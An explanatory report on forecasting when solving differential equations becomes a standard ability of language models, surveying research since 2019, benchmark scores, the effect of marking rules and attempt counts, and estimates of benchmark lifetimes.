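# Forecasting when solving differential equations becomes a standard ability of language models

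## The question and what would answer it

A differential equation relates an unknown function to its own rate of change. Here is a short one:

xy' − y + x = 0

The unknown is y, which depends on x, and y' is its derivative, the rate at which y changes as x grows. Solving the equation means finding a formula for y that makes the left side zero at every x. Physicists and engineers use such equations constantly, because most laws of physics describe rates of change, and students spend a term or more learning to solve them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also solve some of them. The question is when people will stop seeing this as an achievement and expect it of any new model, including the cheap ones.

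### Finding a solution and checking one

One family of solutions is y = x log(c/x), where log is the natural logarithm, x is positive and c can be any positive constant. Anyone who remembers a little calculus can check this in a minute by differentiating. The product rule gives y' = log(c/x) − 1, so xy' = x log(c/x) − x = y − x. Therefore xy' − y + x = 0 for every value of c.

The key step in finding the formula is to divide the equation by x², which gives y'/x − y/x² + 1/x = 0. The first two terms are the derivative of y/x, so that derivative equals −1/x, and y/x is a constant minus log x. Writing the constant as log c gives the formula above. Students learn a method for finding the right divisor for equations of this type. Other types need other methods, and *Introduction to differential equations*, a section of a university textbook, warns that no general method solves them all. Some equations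 have no solution formula in the usual functions. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, give the example of exp(x²), whose integral cannot be expressed in those functions, so neither can the solutions of y' = exp(x²).

Differentiation is routine compared with solving a differential equation, so Lample and Charton worked backwards from solutions to generate problems with known answers for a specialist neural network. For example, they started with the solution y = x log(c/x) and solved for the constant to get c = x exp(y/x). They then differentiated both sides and simplified to get the equation xy' − y + x = 0.

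Checking a solution is usually easy, but not always. A right answer can take several forms. For example, x log(c/x) can also be written as x log c − x log x, or as cx − x log x with the constant renamed. A marker who compares answers symbol by symbol with a key that gives the first form will reject the other two, while a marker who substitutes them into the equation will accept them. But substitution can leave an expression so complicated that software cannot immediately tell whether it equals zero. Wolfram's *How to* guide to checking its own solver recommends simplifying the result, with a stronger method if the solution contains special functions, and trying random numbers, which can expose a wrong answer but cannot prove that an answer is right. Substitution also cannot reveal a missing solution. The equation y' = y² has the solutions y = 1/(c − x) and y = 0, which no value of c produces,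 but an answer that leaves out y = 0 still passes the check. *Grading the Graders* (2026), a paper on verifying language models' reasoning, points out that catching such an omission takes a different kind of checker.

### The terms

The example is an *ordinary* differential equation because y depends on a single variable. If y depended on several, such as position and time, the equation would be *partial*. The example is also *first-order* because only the first derivative appears. A second-order equation involves the rate of change of the rate of change, and its general solution has two free constants instead of the single constant c. A *closed-form* or *symbolic* solution is a formula built from named functions that satisfies the equation exactly. A numerical solution is a table of approximate values, which computers can produce for many equations that have no closed-form solution.

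A *computer algebra system* is software, such as Mathematica, Maple or SymPy, that manipulates formulas by rules its programmers wrote. *Computer Algebra Independent Differential Equations Tests* (2025), a long-running public comparison, tested all three on 25,416 differential equations in October 2025, allowing three minutes of processor time per equation. Maple solved 96.1%, Mathematica 94.9% and SymPy, which is free, 70.6%.

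A *language model* is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Its developers have usually trained it further to follow instructions and work through problems in steps. Nobody programs the rules for differential equations into it. A *general model* is a language model trained for many uses rather than specifically for the task in question. Researchers compare models using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule.

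### Three dates

Someone who says that AI can solve differential equations may mean any of three events, which can happen years apart. An outsider could test for each one. The 90% threshold is a convention, but any forecast needs some threshold.

- *First tuned success* is the date on which a system trained, prompted or equipped specially for the task first gets 90% of the problems right, with one attempt at each.
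- *First general success* is the date on which a leading general model first does the same, given nothing but the plain question.
- The ability is a *standard baseline* once a cheap model, or a small open one that anyone can download, reaches 90% as well. Two softer signs go with it: developers stop reporting the score, and a failure is news.

The test for a standard baseline is a proxy, because the claim is about every new general model and one cheap model passing doesn't show that all of them would. A stricter test would require the cheapest current model from each major developer to pass.

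The distinction between tuned and general is also less clear than the definitions suggest, because *tuned* covers prompting as well as training. *SciML Agents* (2025) tested models that write code to solve differential equations numerically. Newer models often reached high accuracy when the prompt included guidance about the subject, while older or smaller ones gained a lot from extra training on the task. A score that depends on expert guidance in the prompt belongs with the tuned results, even if anyone can use the model.

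Tuned systems usually succeed first, because people build them for tasks that general models cannot yet do. But this order is not guaranteed. *Grading the Graders* tested an agent built around a SymPy checker on 20 problems in symbolic mathematics. The agent solved 16, 15 and 13 of them in three runs, while a plain language model solved all 20 every time. The test was small, but it shows that specialized tools can hurt performance once the general model is strong enough.

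### Choices that move the date

A forecaster must specify several things before answering the question "When will models be able to solve differential equations?" Each choice can shift the date by years.

Results depend on which equations are tested and what the models must produce. Problems built backwards from their solutions always have a closed form, textbook exercises lean towards the types that textbooks teach, and equations written down at random may have no formula at all. In word problems, the solver has to set up the equation first. *Can LLMs Solve Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Samanjata, Santin and colleagues, September 2026) tested five models, none of them among the current leaders, on ten first-order word problems. The models scored 96% to 98% for setting up the equations and lower for producing working code. In one problem, a cold body warms up in a room at 30°F, reaching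 0°F after 10 minutes and 15°F after 20, and the solver must find its starting temperature. The gap to room temperature halves in ten minutes, from 30 degrees to 15, so it was 60 degrees at the start and the body was at −30°F. All five models got the final number wrong. The prompt told them to write code that calls a numerical solver, which is poorly suited to working backwards to a starting value, so the failure is weak evidence about whether they could have found the formula.

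A model's score also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a model answers the same problem six times and gets it right five times. Its single-attempt score is 5/6, or 83%. Its best-of-four score, the chance that at least one of four answers drawn from the six is right, is 100%, because only one of the six is wrong. The chance that all four are right is 33%, because 5 of the 15 ways to pick four answers avoid the wrong one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation, averaged over a benchmark of questions that most people find easy.

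Whether an old result on differential equations counts depends on how many attempts are allowed. The 2019 specialist model solved 77.6% of first-order equations with one answer each, short of the 90% threshold, but passed it with 94.0% when Lample and Charton counted a problem as solved if any of 50 answers passed the check. For dating when the ability becomes standard, the single-attempt score seems the better measure, because people who rely on an ability without thinking about it mostly take the first answer they get. There is still a fair case for the 50-answer rule, since a user with a checker can discard the wrong answers.

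Whether a model can run code matters because computer algebra systems can already solve most textbook equations. A model with access to Maple can copy an equation into one command and succeed about 96% of the time, so the test mostly measures whether it can type the command. With SymPy alone, the same approach solves about 71%, and the model would have to solve the rest itself. Forecasts for models with and without tools therefore concern different events, whose dates could be far apart.

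An average success rate also doesn't show which problems a model can solve reliably. Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *FinancialAuditBench*, tested models on the work of junior auditors, and the best one passed 69% of tasks on a single attempt. If attempts were independent, it would pass eight out of eight about 5% of the time (0.69^8), but the measured figure was 44%. The failures therefore cluster, with the model doing some tasks dependably and others hardly ever. One remedy is to repeat each problem with small changes. *UGMathBench* (2025), a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics that includes differential equations, has three randomized versions of every problem. Kelly and colleagues go further and require four correct answers on each of four variants. The five best models in their study got 96% to 98% on single attempts but passed the stricter test only 86% of the time on average.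 However, most of the wrong answers involved reading images, so the size of the drop may not carry over to equations.

The choice of which models count also matters more under the strict test. Twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, a mix of leading and faster ones, all met the lenient standard of at least one right answer out of sixteen in 98.5% or more of the problem families. The share of families that met the strict standard, with all sixteen right, ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% across the models. A forecaster using the lenient measure would therefore put first general success and the standard baseline close together, but they could be far apart under the strict one.

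This applies beyond mathematics. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft guide from the US standards institute, lists defining the objectives and selecting the benchmarks as the first group of practices, before running the evaluation. A forecast needs the same preparation. A fully specified question might be: by what date will a small open model, on one attempt and without running code, give a correct closed-form solution to 90% of a fresh set of first- and second-order equations of textbook type? If the question were about the leading general model instead, the date may already have passed, though it may not have if the equations were also from harder classes.

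### Base rates and spreads of dates

A *base rate* is how often, or how soon, something happened in a set of comparable past cases. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found 29 saturated, meaning roughly that the best models' scores had become too close to tell apart. Someone who knew only that a benchmark belonged to this group would put its chance of being saturated at 29 in 60, a little under half.

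That is a starting point, but it doesn't yet give a date. The benchmarks ranged in age from one month to 114 months, and the older ones were saturated more often. If a two-year-old benchmark is still unsaturated, we know only that its lifetime exceeds two years. Statisticians call this a *censored case*. Leaving such cases out makes benchmarks seem to saturate faster than they do. The choice of benchmarks also matters, because Akhtar and colleagues mostly kept ones that developers use widely, and a little-used test of differential equations may saturate at a different pace.

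No method yields a single reliable date, so a useful forecast spreads probability over many dates. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 20% chance that the event happens by the middle of 2027, 50% by the end of that year and 80% by the end of 2028, with the last 20% left for later or never. The median is then the end of 2027, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. If the event hasn't happened by the middle of 2027, 80% of the original probability remains, and 30 points of that fall in the second half of the year. The chance that it happens by the end of 2027 therefore drops from 50% to 30/80, or about 38%.

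Past events may also need a range of dates. If a leading model scores 70% on one test and its successor scores 95% on the next, a year later, models crossed the threshold sometime between the two tests. Only testing the models released during that year can narrow the range.

Forecasters disagree about what to base the range of dates on. Some start from benchmark lifetimes and expect models to take about as long to master differential equations as they took on comparable tests. Others take the first success by a model tuned for the task as evidence that neural networks can do it, and estimate how long general models will need to catch up. A third approach is to fit a curve to general models' scores over time and find when it crosses the threshold. Sceptics of the scores answer that a model can pass 90% and still fail when someone changes a coefficient, so a dependable ability would arrive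 later than any of these methods suggests.

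## What language models have done with differential equations since 2019

All forecasters rely on the same short record, whatever their approach. It begins with a specialist network in 2019, and much of the later work also concerns specialist networks. Researchers have tested different equations, allowed different numbers of answers and graded them in different ways, so the scores don't form a single trend.

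### Solving as translation

When Lample and Charton, who worked at Facebook, took up the problem, neural networks were still poor at adding and multiplying whole numbers. The two researchers thought calculus might suit a network better because so much of it is pattern recognition. For example, someone who sees yy'/√(y² + 1) suspects that its integral contains √(y² + 1). So they treated the task as machine translation, with an equation as the input and its solution as the output.

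Translation programs work on sequences of symbols, or tokens, and a formula first has to become such a sequence. Lample and Charton drew each formula as a tree. For xy' − y + x, the left side of the earlier example, the top of the tree is the plus sign. One branch below it holds x alone. The other holds xy' − y, which splits again at the minus sign into xy' and y. Reading from the top, with each operation written before the things it acts on, gives this sequence:

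+ − × x y' y x

The solution x log(c/x) becomes × x log / c x. The notation needs no brackets, and each tree has exactly one sequence. The network read the equation's sequence and wrote the solution's, one token at a time. It was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with only six layers, and larger versions did no better.

A network like this needs millions of solved equations to learn from. Lample and Charton generated them by starting with solutions and working backwards to the equations. This method requires isolating the constant c, so they let c appear only once in each solution. In c log(x + c), for example, c appears twice and can't be isolated using the usual functions.

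Second-order equations take two rounds, one for each constant. Take y = c₁eˣ + c₂e⁻ˣ:

- Isolating c₂ gives c₂ = yeˣ − c₁e²ˣ.
- Differentiating removes c₂ and leaves eˣ(y' + y) − 2c₁e²ˣ = 0.
- Isolating c₁ gives c₁ = ½e⁻ˣ(y' + y).
- Differentiating again and simplifying leaves y'' − y = 0.

The second isolation worked for only about half of the random functions, and Lample and Charton skipped the others. They still generated 40 million equation-solution pairs for each order. The formulas used x, the whole numbers from −5 to 5, ordinary arithmetic and 15 functions such as exp, log and sin. First-order equations averaged about 124 tokens, while their solutions averaged 23.

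Lample and Charton then tested the networks on 5,000 new equations of each order from the same generator. Because Mathematica is slow, they compared it with the networks on only 500 equations of each order.

| | First order (5,000) | Second order (5,000) | First order (500) | Second order (500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, one answer | 77.6% | 43.0% | 81.2% | 40.8% |
| Network, any of 10 answers | 90.5% | 73.0% | 94.0% | 73.2% |
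| Network, any of 50 answers | 94.0% | 81.2% | 97.0% | 81.0% |
| Mathematica, 30 seconds | | | 77.2% | 61.6% |

The 50-answer figures are best-of-k scores with k = 50, so an equation counts as solved if any of the 50 formulas is correct. At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. To get one answer, the program takes the most likely token each time. To get 50, it uses beam search, which keeps the 50 most promising unfinished sequences at each step until they are complete. SymPy then checks each formula by comparing it with the known solution or substituting it into the equation. The network has no way to identify which of its 50 formulas is right, so the score measures the network and the checker together. The 50 answers also aren't independent attempts. For one equation that Lample and Charton print, the ten most likely answers were all correct and differed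 only in how they were written.

Whether the network beats Mathematica also depends on how many answers it is allowed. With one answer, the network led by 4 points on first-order equations and trailed by about 21 on second-order ones. With 50, it led comfortably on both. The paper's claim to outperform Mathematica on differential equations therefore depends heavily on the checker. Mathematica also got no credit for an answer that contained an unsolved integral or a special function. Giving Mathematica more time would probably not have changed the result, since timeouts caused only about a fifth of its failures.

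One of the equations that defeated Mathematica gives a feel for what the network had learned:

3xy cos x − √(9x² sin² x + 1) y' + 3y sin x = 0

The network's first answer, y = c exp(arcsinh(3x sin x)), is right. The equation rearranges to y'/y = (3 sin x + 3x cos x)/√((3x sin x)² + 1). If u = 3x sin x, the right side is u'/√(u² + 1), which integrates to arcsinh(u). A good student who noticed this could solve the equation in two lines. But the equation has this pattern because the problem generator started from the solution, and the network had seen 40 million problems with similar structure, whereas Mathematica's developers were not designing for such problems. A later version of Mathematica solved about 95% of the public collection of equations mentioned earlier.

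Skill at solving problems from one generator may not carry over to problems from another. Networks that Lample and Charton trained on integrals generated one way often did badly on integrals generated another way. The computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote a critique of their paper.

These results are relevant to only one of the three dates, the first tuned success. With one answer per problem, the network missed the 90% threshold on both first- and second-order equations. With 50 answers per problem, it passed only on first-order equations. It would have scored 87.6% on an even mix of the two, so even with 50 answers it fell slightly short of a tuned success in 2019 for the two classes together.

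The 2019 networks still perform well. Moreno Arcas (2026), in *Func-JEPA*, reran them on 200 first-order and 200 second-order problems, adding starting values to fix the constants. They solved 94.5% of the first-order problems and 91.5% of the second-order ones, while SymPy, with ten seconds per problem, solved 62% and 32%. The second-order score isn't comparable with the 81% from 2019, because Moreno Arcas kept only problems that a new model in the same paper could represent, and marked the answers numerically.

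The switch to numerical marking was justified because a symbolic check failed to confirm 29.5% of the first-order solutions and 18.5% of the second-order solutions in the answer key itself. Some of the network's failures in 2019 may also have been correct formulas that SymPy couldn't confirm, although Lample and Charton reduced that risk by comparing answers with the key as well as substituting them into the equations.

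### From translation models to chatbots

In *Pretrained Language Models are Symbolic Mathematics Solvers too!*, Noorbakhsh, Sulaiman and colleagues (2021) asked whether a network already trained on human language could learn the same skill from fewer than forty million examples. They started with mBART, a model with about 610 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) that had been trained to translate English into Romanian, and *fine-tuned* it, or trained it further, on one million of the mathematical examples. For comparison, they trained a network of Lample and Charton's type, with no prior language training, on the same million.

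For integrals the head start helped. The translation model got 92.2% of one test set with a single answer, against 83.4% for the network without it. Differential equations went the other way:

| One answer, one million training examples | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned translation model | 62.2% | 17.9% |
| Lample and Charton's type of network | 71.8% | 39.9% |

With 10,000 or 100,000 training examples, the translation model was ahead on these equations too, but its scores rose more slowly with larger training sets. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Noorbakhsh and colleagues trained the translation model for only 15 passes through the data but trained the other network until it stopped improving, usually after about 100 passes.

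The marking may also have been too harsh on both. Noorbakhsh and colleagues subtracted the model's answer from the reference answer and accepted it if the difference simplified to zero. Taken literally, that rule rejects a correct answer that uses a different name for the constant. The 17.9% may therefore be too low, but the marking error would have to be enormous to hide a true score of 90%. Like the 2019 scores, these results are evidence about when a tuned model first succeeded, and they don't support an earlier date.

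A model can also write a program that computes the solution. *A Neural Network Solves, Explains, and Generates University Math Problems* (2021) used Codex, an OpenAI language model for writing code, to do this. (OpenAI now uses the same name for a coding agent, discussed below.) The questions came from several university courses, including 18.03, MIT's differential equations course. The researchers put a few solved examples in the prompt (few-shot learning) and described the results as human-level. They also argued that programs would cover a broader range of problems than Lample and Charton's trees.

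Codex also generated new questions for each course. The one for 18.03 is to solve dy/dx = 5eˣ with y(2) = 12, which takes a single integration and gives y = 5eˣ + 12 − 5e². The most similar real question from the course is harder, requiring partial fractions and then a sketch of several solutions. Both look easy compared with the 124-token equations of 2019, so calling a problem "university level" doesn't establish how hard it is for a computer.

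This work belongs with the tuned results because the prompt contained worked examples and the model could use a program to do the calculation.

The first recorded test of general chatbots came in 2023, when Frieder and colleagues gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 integrals from Lample and Charton's test sets. This test bears on first general success, but only for the simplest kind of differential equation. Finding an integral amounts to solving y' = f(x), where y doesn't appear on the right. Solving most closed-form equations takes integration and a good deal more, and the difference in difficulty can be large. Lample and Charton's specialist networks, allowed one answer per problem, solved 98.4% of the integrals in one test set and 43.0% of the second-order equations.

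### General models on an undergraduate syllabus

*UGMathBench* shows more fully what general models could do in late 2024. Its problems come from the online homework system of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and include 305 on differential equations, each in three versions.

| Differential equations, one answer | Average over the three versions | All three versions right |
|---|---|---|
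| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 29.5% | 22.6% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 24.7% | 19.3% |
| Mistral Large (open weights) | 24.6% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2-Math-72B (mathematics specialist) | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI, cheap) | 20.7% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 19.0% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2-7B (small, open weights) | 11.8% | 7.5% |

These scores are well below o1-mini's 72.9% on single-variable calculus and 68.0% on the whole benchmark. Differential equations, abstract algebra and financial mathematics had the three lowest average scores across all 23 models.

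Part of the explanation is probably that the problems are hard. Of the benchmark's differential-equation problems, 28% are at difficulty level five of six, compared with 12% of all its problems. The syllabus also goes well beyond first- and second-order equations to include Laplace transforms, systems of equations, series solutions and partial differential equations. A model could be good at textbook solution formulas and still lose marks on most of these topics.

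But the test may have lowered the models' scores by many points. The researchers cut answers off at 2,048 tokens, which is tight for a long derivation. They also compared answers with the key by fixed rules, which can miss correct answers because solutions to differential equations can be written in many forms. (They have since added marking by a language model to their code.) Many problems also have several blanks, all of which must be filled correctly, and the average across the whole benchmark is 2.77. If a problem had that many blanks and the errors were independent, a model that filled 64% of the blanks correctly would complete only 29% of the problems. It is unclear how much of the gap to other subjects this explains, since problems in those subjects have several blanks too.

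o1-mini also tended to fail on every version of the same problems. It got all three versions of a problem right 22.6% of the time, but would have done so less than 3% of the time if it had had the same 29.5% chance on every version of every problem. So there was a group of problems it could nearly always solve and a larger group it could hardly ever solve. Missing methods could explain this pattern, but so could a marking rule that always rejects a certain form of answer.

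For comparison, students answered an average of 56.5% of problems correctly on the first attempt and 96.1% by their last, on a sample of 100 problems from across the benchmark. The homework system lets them try again, so the second figure is a human version of a best-of-k score.

Taken at face value, the table dates first general success on this syllabus to after 2024, and the standard baseline to later still. The cheap GPT-4o mini scored about 9 points below o1-mini, so cheap models can be close to the leaders while both are far below 90%. However, o1-mini was the small version of OpenAI's o1, and the results don't include the full model. OpenAI's later o4-mini also did very well without code on the unaltered problems of ASyMOB, another benchmark of symbolic mathematics, so the low scores of 2024 may be due more to the models of that year and the marking than to any lasting weakness.

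### The leading models of 2026

A search found no papers that test the leading models of 2026 on closed-form solutions of differential equations, though some may exist. Their absence is weak evidence either way about whether the ability has become standard. Researchers may consider the problem solved and have moved on to harder ones, which would fit the soft sign of a standard baseline, that developers stop reporting a score. But this sign only applies to scores that developers used to report, and a test of differential equations was never one of the usual ones.

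The existing evidence is only indirectly relevant to the question. *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations* (2026) tested agents that write programs. Two of them made three attempts at each of 1,024 tasks. GPT-5.5, working in OpenAI's Codex agent, passed 2,101 of the 3,072 runs, and Claude Opus 4.7, working in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 2,107, both a little over 68%.

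The GPT-5.5 agent passed 93% of runs on tasks without coupling and 44% on tasks with coupling, where several unknowns depend on one another. All of Claude's passes used numerical methods. A program that evaluated an exact formula would usually have an error below 10⁻¹², and none of the passing GPT-5.5 programs did. So these runs measure numerical programming by models that were already a generation old when the paper appeared. They don't bear directly on any of the three dates.

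The strongest indirect evidence is in theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations, and a world expert could do a typical one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, working in Codex, got 49 of them (98%) right when it could search the web and run code, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. With code but no web access, it and Claude Opus 5.5 each got 92% right.

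A model that does well on these physics problems presumably knows the textbook methods for differential equations, which physicists meet constantly, but the problems don't necessarily test those methods. One sample problem, about black holes in a curved four-dimensional spacetime, requires the solver to adapt equations from an earlier paper. The resulting differential equations have no closed-form solution, so the solver approximates the solution near the points where the equations break down, then adjusts the unknown starting values until the numerical solution meets the conditions at the far end. The problem took an author of the earlier paper about a day. It is harder than anything in a first course, but it requires a different skill from finding a formula.

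The marking also makes it harder to tell whether the agents solved an equation symbolically or numerically. Chandra and colleagues turned symbolic answers into numbers by supplying values for the physical quantities, which avoids having to recognise equivalent forms of the same formula. But a correct number may then come from a formula, a numerical routine or a mixture of the two. Because the agents could run code throughout, even the formulas may have come partly from a computer algebra system. The result supports the view that leading models with tools have passed 90% on textbook equations, but it is weaker evidence that models without tools have done so.

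The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model with openly available weights, are more informative about the standard baseline. It scored 54% with web access and 50% without, so a wide gap remained between it and the best models on research calculations in October 2026. The gap is probably much narrower on textbook equations, which are much easier, but nobody seems to have measured it.

Chandra and colleagues also mention that AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous questions about any differential equation. It concerns whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Either a proof that they do or a single proven counterexample would settle it, and neither requires a general formula for the solutions. The result is overwhelming evidence of mathematical ability, but only indirect evidence about whether a cheap model will correctly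 solve an exercise on a problem sheet.

### Conserved quantities, a harder class

The question of whether solving differential equations is a standard ability of language models may already be settled for textbook equations. Unsettled cases are easier to find beyond the textbook. One is the search for a *first integral*, a quantity that stays constant while the rest of a system changes.

A weight on a spring, with position x and velocity y, obeys x' = y and y' = −x in suitable units. The quantity x² + y² never changes, because its derivative is 2xx' + 2yy' = 2xy − 2xy = 0. This quantity is the energy, up to a constant factor. Two independent quantities of this kind determine the general solution of a system with two variables, so finding one is a large step towards solving the system, but there is no routine method for finding them in general.

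In *FISolver*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics language model with 1.5 billion parameters, for this task. They generated 400,000 training examples backwards, much as Lample and Charton had done. They chose the conserved quantity and one of the two equations, then derived the other equation from the requirement that the quantity stay constant. For instance, if the quantity is x² + y² and the first equation is x' = y, then 2xy + 2yy' = 0, which gives y' = −x, the spring's other equation. The whole process took about a day on two ordinary graphics cards.

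The model then went through a round of *reinforcement learning*, in which it tries problems and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. A correct formula earned the full reward, and a wrong one earned a partial reward that was larger the fewer symbols separated it from a correct formula.

The test had a normal set and a hard set. The systems in the hard set depend explicitly on time and contain nonlinear functions. The final version of the model, which had been trained on problems like those in the hard set, scored as follows.

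| | Answers allowed | Normal set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISolver | 5 | 41.8% | 33.5% |
| FISolver | 70 | 74.7% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, untuned | 5 | 12.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 5 | 36.6% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1 | not tested | 42.8% |
| Mathematica | | 74.0% | 23.3% |

The headline result, 63.7% for FISolver against 23.3% for Mathematica, overstates FISolver's advantage for two reasons. One is the 70 answers, and the other is that the two programs had different tasks. Mathematica has no command for first integrals, so Zhong and colleagues had it solve the whole system, which amounts to finding two independent conserved quantities. FISolver needed to find only one. A system can easily have one conserved quantity with a short formula but no closed-form general solution, and Mathematica fails on such a system because the solution it is looking for doesn't exist.

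The training experiments also show the dependence on 70 answers. In one variant, Zhong and colleagues rewarded only fully correct formulas. On the normal set, this raised the score with five answers from 43.2% to 45.1% but cut the score with 70 answers from 72.7% to 49.5%. They think the model had settled on a few patterns, so its 70 answers largely repeated one another. Whether the training appears to have worked therefore depends on which score is used.

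The standard version of FISolver did poorly when Zhong and colleagues also tested it on a family of second-order equations whose conserved quantities can contain dozens of operations. Its training examples had at most six. A version they trained on 340,000 synthetic examples modelled on the family scored 28.4%, and adding 7,000 genuine examples raised the score to 35.4%. By the 90% threshold, first tuned success for conserved quantities has not been reached on any of these sets, even with 70 answers allowed on the first two.

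DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is the only general model in the comparison, since both Qwen models are small mathematics specialists. It solved 42.8% of the hard set with a single answer, more than FISolver, the tuned model, solved with five. Tuned models usually come ahead of general ones, but that order may already have reversed for this class while both models were still far from 90%.

Zhong and colleagues report that many of DeepSeek's failures came from running out of room partway through a long argument or ending with a formula it had not justified. Neither problem is obviously permanent. DeepSeek has since released a newer generation, and the comparison included no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so we can't infer from the 42.8% result how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would do. Testing them would be easy, because a program can usually check a proposed conserved quantity by differentiating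 it.

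## The case for forecasting from past benchmark lifetimes

Forecasters who start from past benchmark lifetimes ask how long comparable tests lasted, then adjust the answer only slightly for the details of the task. The record on differential equations can support both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts, and these forecasters distrust both. Every hard task looks special to people who know it well, and its special features are a poor guide to when models will master it.

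Benchmark designers provide some of the best evidence for this view, because they know their tasks well and still misjudge how hard models will find them. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave an example on its podcast in 2026. He had built MirrorCode to be a very hard benchmark, in which a model must recreate an existing program from its documentation and a working copy that it can run but not look inside. Models had solved many of the tasks before the benchmark came out, including one that he guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks.

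### Ten benchmarks and how long they lasted

In the table, a lifetime runs from a benchmark's release to the first score of 90% or more by a leading general model. It measures when a general model first succeeds, not when that success becomes the standard baseline. A plus sign marks a censored case, where the best such score was still below 90% in November 2026.

| Benchmark | Task | Released | Starting score | Reached 90%, or latest score | Months |
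|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects | Sep 2020 | 43.9% | Dec 2023 | 39 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | Mar 2021 | 6.9% | Sep 2024 | 42 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic word problems | Oct 2021 | about 55% | Mar 2023 | 17 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | Nov 2023 | 38.8% | Nov 2025 | 24 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | Aug 2024 | 33.2% | about Apr 2026 | 20 |
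| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | Nov 2024 | under 2% | by Sep 2026 | 22 at most |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | Jan 2025 | under 10% | 65.0% | 22+ |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract grid puzzles | Mar 2025 | 3% | by Nov 2026 | 20 at most |
| Remote Labor Index | Real freelance projects | Oct 2025 | 2.5% | 41.3% | 13+ |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Interactive puzzles | Mar 2026 | under 1% | 79% | 8+ |

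Some of these dates are firmer than others. The three oldest come from developers' own launch reports. Google's Gemini Ultra reached 90.0% on MMLU using 32 sampled answers per question, and models giving a single answer reached that score in 2024. GPT-4 passed 90% on GSM8K after OpenAI included some of the benchmark's practice problems in its training data, so the result is closer to that of a model tuned for the benchmark. OpenAI's o1 models passed 90% on MATH.

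Epoch AI lists Grok 4 at 87% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025. CodeSOTA, a leaderboard site, lists Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released that November, at 91.9%.

SWE-bench Verified is easy to misdate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts performance in 2025 at close to 100% of the human baseline, but the raw scores it gives for two leading models of late 2025 are about 76% and 77%. Live in the Future (2026) repeats the 100% figure without mentioning the human baseline, then gives 87.6% as the leading score on 16 April 2026. The first score above 90% seems to be the 93.9% that R&D World (2026) lists for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, whose test results were circulating by early May.

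FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2 each crossed the threshold at some point between two known scores. On FrontierMath, Claude Fable 5 scored roughly 87% to 88% in June 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026), and the best score was 94% by September, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). On ARC-AGI-2, the best score rose from 84.6% in February 2026 to 95.8% in November. The table uses the later date for both, so these two lifetimes may be a little too long.

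Among the unfinished benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam stands at 65.0% with tools and 60.9% without, in the latest results that Vellum compiled. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. ARC-AGI-3 counts as unfinished only on its standard set-up, since a model has already scored 100% with a set-up adapted for it.

The date when models reach a given score can also depend on who tests them. When Anthropic released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it reported 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI's best dated scores rose from 60% to 87% in the ten months from September 2024. At that pace, a ten-point difference shifts the date by nearly four months.

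The choice of end point matters even more. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond in late 2024, above the human experts' 81.2%, so the benchmark lasted about 13 months if its lifetime ends when a model beats the experts. It lasted 24 months if the end point is a score of 90%. Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks models by a combined index, dropped the benchmark as saturated in September 2026, at 34 months. By then, the top score recorded by another tester, Vals AI, was 95.45% (*GPQA Diamond*, 2026).

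GPQA Diamond gives a hint of how long cheaper models take to follow the leading ones. By April 2026, CodeSOTA listed Gemini 3 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line, at 90.4%, and two models with openly available weights, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro Max, at 90.5% and 90.1%. They therefore lagged Gemini 3 Pro by five months at most. Neither of the open models is small, so these scores don't show when a model that runs on an ordinary computer could do the same.

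### Making use of the unfinished cases

Three of the ten benchmarks are censored cases. Medical statisticians have the same problem when some patients in a trial are still alive at its end. Their usual solution is the *Kaplan–Meier estimate*, which works out the share of cases that survive past each age:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n)

The product has one factor for each age up to t at which at least one case ended. In each factor, n is the number of cases unfinished and still under observation just before that age, and d is the number that ended at that age. A censored case counts in n while it is under observation, but never in d.

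| Age in months | n | d | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 87.5% |
| 20 | 7 | 2 | 5/7 | 62.5% |
| 22 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 50.0% |
| 24 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 33.3% |
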